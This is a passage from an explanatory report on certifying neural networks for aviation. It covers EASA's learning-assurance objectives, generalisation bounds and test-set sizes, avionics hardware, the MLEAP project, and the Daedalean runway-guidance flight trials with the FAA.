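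For safety-related uses, EASA explains independence as the test set sharing no data points with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this is too weak for video. Two images taken a second apart are different data points but show almost the same scene, so a network could do well on one because it had memorized the other. Keeping all the images from each flight in the same set would avoid this.

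### Training, and the first round of tests

Applicants complete most of the paperwork for training before it begins. Under LM-01 and LM-02, they describe the type of network, the training algorithm, how the starting weights are set and the expected performance on each data set. The plan must also link the loss function, the number that training minimizes, to the performance that matters. For the detector, a missed aircraft may be far worse than a false alarm, so a loss function that treats the two alike could yield a network that scores well but is wrong for the job. For now, EASA also rules out networks that keep learning in service.

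During training, the developer runs the algorithm, checks the result on the validation set, makes a change and repeats the process. After choosing a candidate, the developer evaluates it on the test set and estimates how it will perform on unseen data. EASA has a separate objective, LM-04, for that estimate.

An average over the test set can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector finds 99.8% of aircraft in ordinary light but only 60% of those close to a low sun. If aircraft close to a low sun make up 2% of those in the test set, the overall score is 0.98 × 99.8% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 99%. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to check performance in separate regions of the operating conditions as well as overall.

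EASA and Daedalean also warn against assuming that the network's confidence scores are accurate. About 70% of detections with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct, but modern networks often don't meet this standard. Developers can usually fix this by rescaling the scores after training. If they don't, the tracker will give some detections too much weight.

### Moving the network to the aircraft

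The training computers and the avionics computer represent the same network differently, so developers usually export it to a neutral file format and then import it into the avionics software. Each transfer can introduce changes. Two programs may treat the edge of an image differently or use different default settings. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, because computers round intermediate results.

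The obvious check is to compare outputs. Write *f*(*x*) for the trained model's output on an image *x*, and *g*(*x*) for the inference model's. Cima and colleagues distinguish several conditions, from strongest to weakest:

- *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible image. Everything the developer has shown about the trained model then holds for the inference model too.
- The difference between *g*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) is smaller than some ε for every image. Accuracy carries over, with an extra margin for error.
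- The outputs agree on all but a small share of images, or are close on average.

The last is the easiest to show and the least reassuring, since that small share could consist of exactly the images with low sun.

Compression makes equality even harder to achieve. Training typically uses 32-bit numbers, but an avionics processor may work much faster with 8-bit ones, which have only 256 possible values. The conversion, called quantisation, spreads those values over the range of the original numbers. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the spacing is 2/255, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.5 becomes 64 steps, which is 0.502, so the error is about 0.002. If one unusually large weight stretches the range to ±10, the spacing grows to 0.078, and 0.5 becomes 6 steps, or 0.471. That error is about fifteen times as large, and the errors in most of the other weights grow too.

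The numbers passing through the network need ranges too. Developers can set these in advance by running sample images, but the ranges may not suit images unlike the samples. Cima and colleagues favour imitating the rounding during training, so that the network adapts to it and the first round of tests already includes any loss of accuracy. Pruning also belongs in the training phase, because developers usually retrain a network after removing weights. In one experiment Cima and colleagues cite, pruning about 30% of the arithmetic from an image network lowered its average error rate from 6.75% to 6.60%, though the two versions may fail on different images. Under Objective LM-06, the applicant documents such optimisations and assesses their effect.

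The training software is also a difficulty. Under DO-178C, a tool that could insert an error into airborne software may need its own approval unless someone verifies its output. TensorFlow, a popular training framework, had more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files in April 2021. It often runs on chips with closed-source drivers, sometimes in a rented data centre. Cima and colleagues admit that such an environment might never meet the requirements. Objective LM-03 requires the applicant to document how far the safety case relies on the training environment.

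EASA and Daedalean rely as little as possible on the inference model matching the trained model. The usual mathematical guarantees about unseen data depend on the type of network, the data and the measured error, and hardly at all on how training arrived at the weights. A developer can therefore measure the inference model's error directly on the aircraft's own hardware and base the guarantee on that. Comparing the two models then serves mainly as a sanity check.

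This is a sensible answer, but it goes back to relying largely on measurement instead of careful development, and measurement can only support error rates high enough to show up in a test set of realistic size. Avionics processors are also not built to run huge test sets quickly.

### Why graphics processors are a problem

The hardware has to be fast. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images per second could need around ten trillion operations per second. Daedalean estimated that its own products need two to five trillion per camera. Ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow. Graphics processors (GPUs), which most developers use to train networks, are fast enough, but Daedalean decided against them.

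Daedalean gives its reasons in an appendix to CoDANN II. The company kept the appendix confidential at first and made it public in January 2024, according to EASA's page for *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). The main problem is that GPU makers treat much of the information an applicant needs as a trade secret. Under EASA's guidance on airborne electronics, an applicant is expected to have the chip's manuals and its list of known faults, and to show that unused functions cannot disturb the used ones. Daedalean signed legal agreements and partly reverse-engineered an open-source driver, but still could not get enough information.

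Some of its findings were discouraging. One AMD chip came with about 650 kilobytes of built-in code that controls power and work scheduling, among other things, and outsiders cannot predict how that code will react to heat or cold. Manufacturers may also switch off faulty areas of a chip and sell it anyway, so two chips sold as the same product can differ in timing because data take different routes around the disabled areas. Manufacturers also replace their designs every few years, while an aircraft needs support for much longer.

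A separate objection concerns timing. EASA's guidance for multicore processors assumes that each program stays on its assigned core, whereas a GPU constantly distributes work among thousands of small units. Daedalean called compliance hard but "not infeasible". The units mostly run the same short program on different parts of an image, so engineers could measure a few such programs and predict how long they take.

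Daedalean preferred field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. Engineers can inspect and test the circuits they put on an FPGA, but they then have to verify those circuits and the software that translates the network for them. The appendix describes one small company's experience up to May 2021 and explains a choice it had already made. A buyer with larger orders might get more cooperation from the manufacturers, although Daedalean thought the aviation market too small to give them a reason to change.

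### Testing on the target and putting the system together

After choosing the hardware, the developer runs the inference model on it and measures accuracy again, along with memory use and the longest time the model can take to produce an answer. Timing matters because even a correct detection is useless if it comes too late for the aircraft to turn away.

After training, engineers use the network to review the data again, which can reveal that it has learned the wrong cue. Cima and colleagues mention traffic cones that were consistently detected as helicopters. To find out why, engineers can search the training data for images that produce similar activations in the network, or map the pixels that most influenced the detection. If the map highlights the background instead of the aircraft, the data probably contained a misleading pattern. Some mapping methods produce convincing pictures even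 for an untrained network, so Cima and colleagues suggest comparing maps from trained and untrained versions, which should look clearly different.

Last, the developer connects the network to the tracker and the cockpit display and tests the whole system against the original requirements. The tracker helps with isolated mistakes, such as a reflection that lasts for one image. It helps much less with a traffic cone that the network misidentifies as a helicopter in every image. So the developer needs to know how often the network is wrong and whether its errors occur in consecutive images.

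Neither project worked out what should happen after approval. If Daedalean retrained the detector on a year of new flights, the detector would have new weights and would probably make new mistakes, even if the requirements and hardware stayed the same. CoDANN II lists retraining as a topic still to be addressed, so it does not settle which steps of the W the company would have to repeat.

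## Can a developer show how a network will perform on unseen data?

Daedalean's engineers can measure the detector's error rate on the images they have, but safety engineers need to know its error rate on images that nobody has taken yet. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. If a network misses 1% of the aircraft in its training images and would miss 3% in service, the gap is two percentage points. Nobody can observe the second figure before the network is used in flight, so the developer has to work out an upper limit for it.

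### What objective LM-04 requires

EASA defines the gap for a network *f* trained on a data set *D*. Write E_in for the error on the training data and E_out for the expected error in operation:

G(*f*, *D*) = |E_out(*f*) − E_in(*f*, *D*)|

Under objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A bound of this kind has two tolerances, ε for the size of the gap and δ for the risk that the bound is wrong:

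P(G(*f*, *D*) < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability reflects chance in which training data are collected. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if many teams each collected a training set of the same size under the same conditions, more than 95% of them would get a gap below one percentage point. LM-04 sets no value for either tolerance. Under a later objective, LM-14, the applicant checks the proposed bound against the test set.

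EASA expects the objective to be harder to meet for networks that learn without labelled examples. This is one reason it restricts them to assurance level D for now.

### Limits based on the network's complexity

One way to get a bound is to measure how flexible the network is. A model that could fit any labels would score well on its training data whether or not it had learned anything useful, so a good score would be little evidence of learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis formalized this idea in 1971. The VC dimension of a family of models, *d*, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, *d* is 3. A line can separate three points (unless they lie in a row) however they are sorted into two classes, but no set of four points can be separated in every possible way.

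EASA gives the following bound for *N* training examples:

G < √( (*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N* )

For a simple model with *d* = 10 and a million training examples, the error in service is at most 1.1 percentage points higher than in training, with 95% confidence. But image networks often have millions of weights, and their VC dimension is usually at least as large. With *d* = 1,000,000 and the same number of examples, the gap could be as large as 83 points. With ten million images, the limit is 55 points. Lowering it to one point would take about 124 billion images, or roughly 3,900 years of flying at one image per second. Common textbook versions of the formula have an extra term that makes the limit higher.

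The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution of data and every network in the family, including one that has only memorised its examples. Large networks often do far better in practice, but the VC dimension is the same whichever network training finds.

PAC-Bayes bounds do take account of it. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution *P* over the possible weights. Training leads to a second distribution, *Q*, concentrated on weights that work well. The further *Q* has moved from *P*, the weaker the guarantee. A common version measures this distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL:

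E_out(*Q*) ≤ E_in(*Q*) + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / 2*N* )

With 100,000 examples and a divergence of 1,000, the added term is about seven percentage points, however many weights the network has. That is small enough for the bound to rule out some error rates, but it is a lot for a safety system. The divergence can also be much larger than 1,000 unless the developer trains with the bound in mind. In addition, the guarantee applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from *Q*, while an aircraft carries one frozen network.

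EASA also mentions compression, since a simpler network that does the same job has a tighter bound. Based on the first CoDANN report, it concludes overall that the bounds for large models are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open the possibility of tighter bounds in future and suggests measuring the error on a test set in the meantime.

### Limits based on a test set

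Once training is over, the network no longer changes, and each new test image is like a toss of the same biased coin. The number of weights stops mattering. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error can stray from the true one after *n* independent tests:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*n*ε²)

An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires ε = 0.01 and a right-hand side of 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 images. That number is manageable, but the developer needs these images in addition to the training data.

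The calculation assumes that the developer tests one network once. If the team instead picks the best of 100 candidates by their test scores, the required *n* rises to about 41,500, provided that the team fixed all 100 in advance. That is still too few if the engineers study the mistakes and design the next candidate to avoid them, because that candidate then depends on the test images. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control. EASA notes that a team that returns to an earlier step after a disappointing test may have to collect a new test set.

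Safety claims usually concern errors much rarer than 1%. A network with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. For *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *n* = 300,000, that chance is 5%, so passing all 300,000 tests shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. In general, the developer needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*.

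| Claim, at 95% confidence | Independent samples |
|---|---|
| Error rate known to within 1 percentage point | 18,400 |
| Error rate known to within 0.1 percentage points | 1,840,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, no failures seen | 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100,000, no failures seen | 300,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000,000, no failures seen | 3,000,000,000 |

A single failure in the run makes things worse. The claim of 1 in 100,000 then needs about 474,000 tests.

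### Frames, landings and flight hours

These figures count independent samples, but video frames are not independent. A camera that takes ten images per second during a five-minute approach produces 3,000 images of the same runway, taken on the same day, through the same lens and in similar light. If low sun makes the network miss the runway in one image, the network will probably miss it in many of the following images too.

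Statisticians account for correlation between images from the same landing by calculating an effective sample size. If each landing supplies *m* images, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of them, then *n* images are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred landings supply 300,000 images, which would be enough to support the claim of 1 in 100,000 if the images were independent. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth only about 1,000 independent images. Even that overstates the evidence, because the formula is meant for averages, not rare failures. It is safer to count landings, and a hundred landings without a failure show only that fewer than about 3% of landings fail.

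Correlation also affects how often errors on single images add up to a system failure. Suppose the camera takes 36,000 images per hour, the network gets 1% of them wrong, and the tracker can cope with nine errors in a row but not ten.

- If the errors are independent, the chance of ten in a row from any given image is 0.01¹⁰. The system fails about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ times per hour, far less often than even the catastrophic limit allows.
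- If a wrong image is followed by another wrong one 90% of the time, the errors come in runs with an average length of ten. There are 36 runs per hour, and 0.9⁹, or 39%, of them reach ten images. The system fails about 14 times per hour.

Both networks have the same accuracy, so the developer can infer almost nothing about safety from accuracy without data on how errors cluster. The developer also has to convert failures per landing to failures per flight hour, the unit used for the allowed frequencies. If flights last two hours and each ends in one landing, one failure per 100,000 landings is one failure per 200,000 flight hours.

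### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Testing on the three billion samples in the table would be just as impractical for ordinary software. If each sample is an hour of operation, 10,000 test rigs running day and night would need about 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting again. Butler and Finelli, whose 1993 paper the AFE 87 team cited, also considered whether developers could avoid this testing by having several teams write separate versions of a program, each only moderately reliable, and having the aircraft compare their outputs. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but showing that they do, at such low rates, takes as much testing as before. The same objection applies to two networks trained on similar data.

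Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, researchers on software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by calculating how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. Suppose a system has run for *T* hours without failing, and we knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand. The chance that it survives another *t* hours is then *T* / (*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. Anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion after a feasible amount of testing must therefore have had other reasons to be almost sure of it before the testing began.

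Regulators trust ordinary software partly because its development process has a long service record. Learning assurance is meant to provide the same confidence in networks, but it has no such record yet. The more promising approach is to design the system so that the network can be less reliable. If the rest of the system can tolerate a failure in one landing out of 1,000, about 3,000 test landings without a failure are enough, which is expensive but possible.

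### What MLEAP tested

EASA needed practical methods for LM-04 and the objectives around it, so it started a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The European Union's Horizon Europe programme paid for the project, and the European Commission delegated its management to EASA. EASA's leaflet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)* lists a budget of €1,457,400 and a contract running from May 2022 to May 2024. The contractor was Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus. Its partners were LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis, a small company that sells software for checking networks' robustness.

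They worked on three applications, with data and models from Airbus and from open sources:

| Application | What the network does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribes spoken instructions despite noise and varied accents, including French and Chinese | 10% of words wrong |
| Visual inspection | Finds dents and lightning damage on aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu | Reproduces the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones | Complete agreement with the tables |

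The project had three research tasks, on data, generalisation and robustness.

**Data.** All the calculations above assume that the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. For simple parameters like altitude and brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests such as chi-square. If 30% of the flying takes place below 1,000 feet but only 10% of the images come from there, such a test will show the mismatch. Whole images are harder to check. In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's findings, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. They used more than 80 references to choose methods, then tried these on small practice data sets, larger ones and finally the aviation data.

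The methods in the MLEAP Consortium's full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), included plots of the data in a few dimensions, measures of entropy (roughly, how varied the data are) and neuron coverage, which records the parts of a network that a data set activates. Few methods failed outright, but none could isolate the effect of even some of the fifteen factors. Galibert and colleagues call the results "fuzzy", which explains why EASA expects so much expert judgement. Experiments on numerical representations of speech gave nothing useful. The underlying problem is that measuring what is missing from a data set requires already knowing everything that should be in it.

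They also describe a conflict between the two goals. A representative data set may contain too few rare cases for the network to learn from, because it includes them only as often as they occur. In testing, the developer can include extra rare cases and then correct for their frequency. The earlier detector found 99.8% of aircraft in ordinary light and 60% of those near a low sun, so a test set with equal numbers of both would give an average of 79.9%. Weighting the two results by how often the conditions occur in service, 98% and 2%, again gives about 99%, and the estimate for low sun is based on far more images than a representative test set of the same size would provide. The correction is only accurate if the developer knows how often low sun occurs in service.

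The consortium tested several bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on unseen data. It used FashionMNIST, a public collection of small pictures of clothing, and then the aviation applications, calculating some bounds before training and others afterwards. The results varied with the network's design, so conclusions from one method did not apply to another. Some bounds gave precise limits on the gap for moderately sized networks, but Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds were "inconclusive" for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who reduced such a measure could end up with a worse network.

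The researchers tried to correct for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu application by adding artificial examples and by using a loss function that gives some cases more weight. Neither clearly improved generalisation. They also question what a target like 95% accuracy means without a statement of how the other 5% of cases are distributed. They advise combining bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, a statistical method that later researchers applied to runway detection.

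**Robustness.** EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns small changes in normal inputs, from robustness, which concerns adverse ones. The consortium compared three ways of checking them:

- Statistical methods run the network on many test cases. They suit most of the properties the consortium considered, but no sample can cover all possible images.
- Formal methods prove properties mathematically. For most networks they cover only small regions around particular inputs.
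- Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert review of outputs, are practical but provide less confidence. The consortium would consider them for applications of low criticality.

It recommends using them together. Its favourable view of formal methods deserves some caution because Numalis sells a tool based on them, though the consortium acknowledges that these methods have difficulties with large networks.

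The project ended with a six-step procedure for developers, from checking the data to repeating the checks whenever the system's requirements change. Galibert and colleagues say much more scientific work is needed, especially for tasks other than classification, such as transcription. The outcome was disappointing for LM-04 because EASA had expected MLEAP to refine its suggested means of compliance. The project confirmed that complexity bounds work for modest networks but do not settle how the deep networks that manufacturers want to use with cameras will perform on unseen data.

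### Guarantees for single predictions and for whole tables

Since then, some researchers have turned from the network's overall error to the uncertainty of each output. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Several of them work at Airbus. A simple form of the method goes like this:

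1. Set aside 999 images on which the true position of the runway is known.
2. For each one, work out how much the network's box would have to grow to contain the whole runway.
3. Sort these margins from smallest to largest and take the 950th.
4. Enlarge every future box by that margin.

A new box will then contain the runway at least 95% of the time. The method needs no assumption about how the network works, so it avoids the problem with complexity bounds. But it assumes that the new image comes from the same conditions as the 999. The 95% is also an average, so the boxes could contain the runway almost always in clear weather and much less often in haze. The method also can't help when the network draws no box, because there is nothing to enlarge. Zouzou and colleagues also propose a new accuracy score that takes the enlarged boxes into account.

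Conformal prediction also requires large samples. To guarantee all but one in 100,000 boxes, the developer needs at least 99,999 calibration images, and for all but one in a billion, nearly a billion. The method is therefore a good way to indicate to the rest of the system how far to trust a box, but it cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates on its own.

Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate points on a runway and estimate its uncertainty about each one. The system uses these estimates to calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers judged the uncertainty estimates by calibration (whether errors are as large as predicted) and sharpness (whether the predicted ranges are narrow). Calibration alone is not enough, because a network that always gave very wide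 ranges could be well calibrated but useless to a pilot.

Developers can get a different guarantee when they can list every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. As in PYCASX, the networks compress a table that already contains the correct advice for each combination of distance, angle, speed and so on. The researchers ran the networks on every entry and, wherever a network was wrong, put the correct advice in a small table of exceptions. In operation, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

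The networks were right on 99.65% of entries for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions out of 2.2 million entries in the first system and 810,000 out of 36 million in the second. With the exceptions included, the answers match the table every time, so the gap is zero. Even a poor network would pass, but it would need a longer list of exceptions. The two systems take up about 5 and 223 mebibytes, compared with 4 gibibytes for the benchmark table.

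The guarantee holds only at the points in the table. Real distances and angles fall between them, and the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The simplified version for turns also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A full version of the drone system would have about 1.2 billion entries in each of its parts, compared with about 54,000 here. The approach cannot work for cameras, because the number of possible colour images in a single 512 × 512 tile has about 1.9 million digits, and no table lists the right answer for each.

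According to Christensen and colleagues, the proposed Issue 03 of EASA's guidance splits LM-04 into two objectives, S-LM-06 for a priori evidence and SU-LM-14 for a posteriori evidence. They argue that their exhaustive check satisfies SU-LM-14, but that theoretical bounds are still too loose for large networks to satisfy S-LM-06. A developer of a camera system would have the same problem with S-LM-06, and would have to rely on a finite test set for SU-LM-14. Issue 03 may still change, since EASA (2026) still called it "Proposed" in a paper for a conference that September.

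## What did the runway-guidance projects find?

Daedalean had a camera system of this kind. On 31 March 2021, the company flew it along the Atlantic coast of Florida with two FAA staff members invited on board, as part of a joint research project that had begun in September 2020. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the work. Daedalean wrote the 140-page report, and the FAA published it.

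Daedalean's system flew, and its engineers measured how well parts of it worked, but the project was never an application for regulatory approval.

### From a camera image to a glide path

The system is meant for small private aircraft, and one aim was to find out whether it could serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone jams it. It works in six steps:

1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second.
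2. A first neural network looks for runways, and ordinary software tracks them from image to image.
3. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels.
4. A second network, the runway extractor, describes the runway's outline with six numbers.
5. Ordinary software converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.
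6. A Kalman filter, which combines each new estimate with a prediction of how the aircraft has moved, smooths the result before it reaches the display.

Two of the six numbers locate the vanishing point, where the sides of the runway would appear to meet if they went on forever. Three are angles, and the sixth is the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. The engineers decided against using only the four corners because trees can hide a corner, and a small error in one can greatly change the calculated altitude.

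A single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database listed a 23-metre runway as 20 metres wide, every calculated distance and height would be 13% too small, though the angles would still be right.

The display draws the network's outline over the camera image, which has the practical advantage of letting a pilot see whether the outline fits the runway. If it does, and the width is right, the calculated position will also be right, regardless of how the network produced the outline.

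The system gives guidance only from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, with the sun at least 5° above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 kilometres. The runway must have a hard surface and visible markings.

### A large data set, but no test set

The engineers had more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person took about 20 seconds to label a real image, so labelling all the real images took around 1,100 hours. Rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the training images brought the number of examples to about 100 million.

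To check whether its dataset was complete, one project team divided the position parameters into a grid of 1,000 cells, as EASA suggests. About 700 cells contained at least one image. The empty cells represented situations too dangerous to collect data in, such as a steep approach from far off to one side. The dataset also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and included too little bad weather.

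The project had no test set. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still being designed and that a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. They used the validation images instead, so nobody measured the finished network on labelled images that had played no part in its development.

They sorted the validation images by how unfamiliar they were. The table shows the errors in one of the six numbers, the distance from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway, after training had processed 27 million examples. The last column compares the errors with the network's own estimates of its uncertainty. If those estimates were accurate, about 68% of errors would be within one predicted standard deviation.

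| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images left out of training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| New approaches to a known runway, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches to a known runway, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches to a known runway, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
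| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The error in the first row may be low partly because the camera took those images within a fraction of a second of a training image. The median error was about eleven times as large on runways absent from training. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways and needed further development.

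The researchers also checked which parts of the image the network used. Blurring the runway usually increased the errors much more than blurring the background did, so the network was relying mostly on the runway, even when its answer was wrong.

### How the network estimated its own uncertainty

The last column of the table is more worrying than the errors themselves because it shows that, on unfamiliar runways, the network's stated uncertainty was often small when its reading was far off. A pilot therefore could not rely on the stated uncertainty to decide which readings to ignore.

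The runway extractor actually consists of four networks with the same design. Each outputs its six numbers together with an estimate of how large its errors are likely to be, which should grow when the runway is distant or blurred. The engineers trained the four from different random starting weights, so that disagreement between them would reveal gaps in the training. For each of the six numbers, the software calculates

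total variance = average of the four stated variances + variance of the four answers

Suppose each of the four networks outputs a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and their predictions are 10, 12, 18 and 20. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the predictions is 17, so the combined standard deviation is √21, or about 4.6 pixels. But if all four predict 15 when the true value is 40, the variance of the predictions is zero and the combined standard deviation is only 2 pixels. This could easily happen because the four networks were trained on the same data.

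To detect unfamiliar inputs, the software discards an answer if the combined uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A separate check rejects images that are too dark, too bright or too blurred. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the uncertainty check on false detections from earlier flights, in which the first network had found a runway that was not there. At the chosen threshold, the check accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were genuine. This is good evidence that the check can recognise a picture without a runway, but weaker evidence that it can catch errors on a real but unfamiliar runway, where all four networks may make the same mistake.

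The engineers also calculated that a proper test with a million images would determine the average error in each of the six numbers to within 0.03 predicted standard deviations, with less than a one in ten million chance of being wrong. This assumes the errors follow a normal distribution. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

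The example has two weaknesses. The smaller one is that errors persisted for about three seconds, or 18 images, so a million images provide only as much information as about 55,000 independent ones. This makes the limits about four times as wide, which is tolerable. The more serious one is that the calculation uses figures from the validation images, and Balduzzi and colleagues left out one runway because the errors there were clearly biased. More images of other runways would never reveal such a bias. To learn how often a new runway produces biased errors, a developer has to count runways rather than images, and this project had data from only 14 airports.

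The Kalman filter also has much more trouble with an error that points the same way for several seconds than with independent errors. In simulations of two landing approaches, the filter removed most of the noise, but the engineers had drawn an independent error for every image. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete analysis would have to deal with persistent errors.

### What happened in Florida

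The team mounted the camera under the wing of an experimental Cessna 182. The onboard computer used a graphics processor, which Daedalean had decided not to use in its products, and the software was not meant to satisfy DO-178C. The engineers had also disabled the check for unfamiliar inputs because it was unfinished.

The report's summary lists eighteen approaches over two flights, but its appendix has data for twenty. On the first approach, the system detected the runway at about 1.9 nautical miles, and its guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the way down. The team had nothing more precise than GPS to compare with, though they assumed it could be off by ten metres. The system also gave good guidance on several approaches at Vero Beach, an airport that was not in the training data.

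Other approaches went less well:

- In sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The computer was so slow that the first network ran only once every 1.4 seconds.
- With parallel runways in view, the system sometimes failed to settle on the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance.
- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as though it were a runway.
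- The database had a slightly wrong width for one runway, which made the calculated distance and height too small.
- On two approaches during the second flight, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance.

The last failure is the most serious, but it appears only in the appendix of the main account of the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues write there that the newer version, which checks for unfamiliar inputs, easily detects the situation and gives no guidance, but the flights used an earlier version.

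Accounts of the evening approaches differ too. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system gave useful guidance even when the runway was barely visible in its images, but the FAA pilots said it did not detect the runway although they could see it themselves. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view. Some of these approaches also took place after sunset, outside the operating limits.

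In the hazard assessment, wrong guidance given without warning is a major failure if the pilot can see the runway and a catastrophic one if the aircraft is landing itself. The guidance function therefore needs assurance level C in the first case and level A in the second. Twenty approaches with a prototype are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but they did show that this failure was possible.

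### What the FAA did and did not endorse

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well, that they understood its failures, and that the study provides "all the elements for a complete safety assessment". The last claim is too generous because the project had no test set and its hardware and software were unsuitable for certification. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the work was not a full certification exercise. In the introduction, they promise a concluding chapter on future work and risks, but the report does not have one.

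The study is more useful as a trial of the W-shaped process. One goal was to test whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's requirements, so Balduzzi and colleagues compared it with the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C. Quality assurance and version control carry over directly. Structural coverage means little in a neural network, so they propose checking instead whether the test images cover the operating conditions. This is a sensible replacement, but it can only find gaps in the coverage of conditions that somebody thought to list.

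The FAA funded the research, sent staff to observe the flights and put the report on its website in May 2022, according to a press release carried by AVweb (2022). According to a notice at the front of the report, the findings are the authors' own and are not FAA policy, and the government does not endorse products. The FAA therefore did not approve the landing system or the W-shaped process, but it planned to use the results in developing its policy.

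The first EASA-Daedalean report used the same landing system as its example and analysed the network that detects runways, so the FAA study concentrated on the runway extractor and added real development records and flights. The two reports agree on the process, but this is weak confirmation because the same company supplied the system for both.

EASA also kept the landing system as a worked example in its guidance, alongside an automatic taxiing system it studied with Boeing. On EASA's scale for dividing work between human and machine, showing guidance to a pilot is AI Level 1 (assistance). Balduzzi and colleagues place a fully autonomous landing at AI Level 2 to 3.

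### What Airbus demonstrated

Airbus had already used cameras to land a much larger aircraft. Its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) began in June 2018. In *Airbus demonstrates first fully automatic vision-based take-off* (2020), Airbus reported that an aircraft had used image recognition to keep to the runway centreline and lift off, without the airport's ground-based radio landing system. AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) says the project used an A350-1000, a wide-body airliner.

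The project ended that June after more than 500 flights. About 450 of them collected video, and six tested the automatic system, with five take-offs and landings per flight, according to *Airbus concludes ATTOL with fully autonomous flight tests* (Airbus, 2020). Those 30 landings are far too few to support a safety claim. Even if all of them succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of landings fail. Airbus described ATTOL as a technology demonstrator, so it belongs with the systems that flew.

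A successor, a demonstrator launched in 2022, is meant to land and taxi the aircraft if a crew member is incapacitated. Acubed, the Airbus unit that developed the image recognition, describes it in *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*.

Such projects are hard for outsiders to compare because each team tests on its own images. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents enhanced data sets for testing landing systems, criticises earlier work for typically relying on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely detailing the operational design domain. Shared images at least let teams test their networks on the same runways.

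### Checking each position in flight

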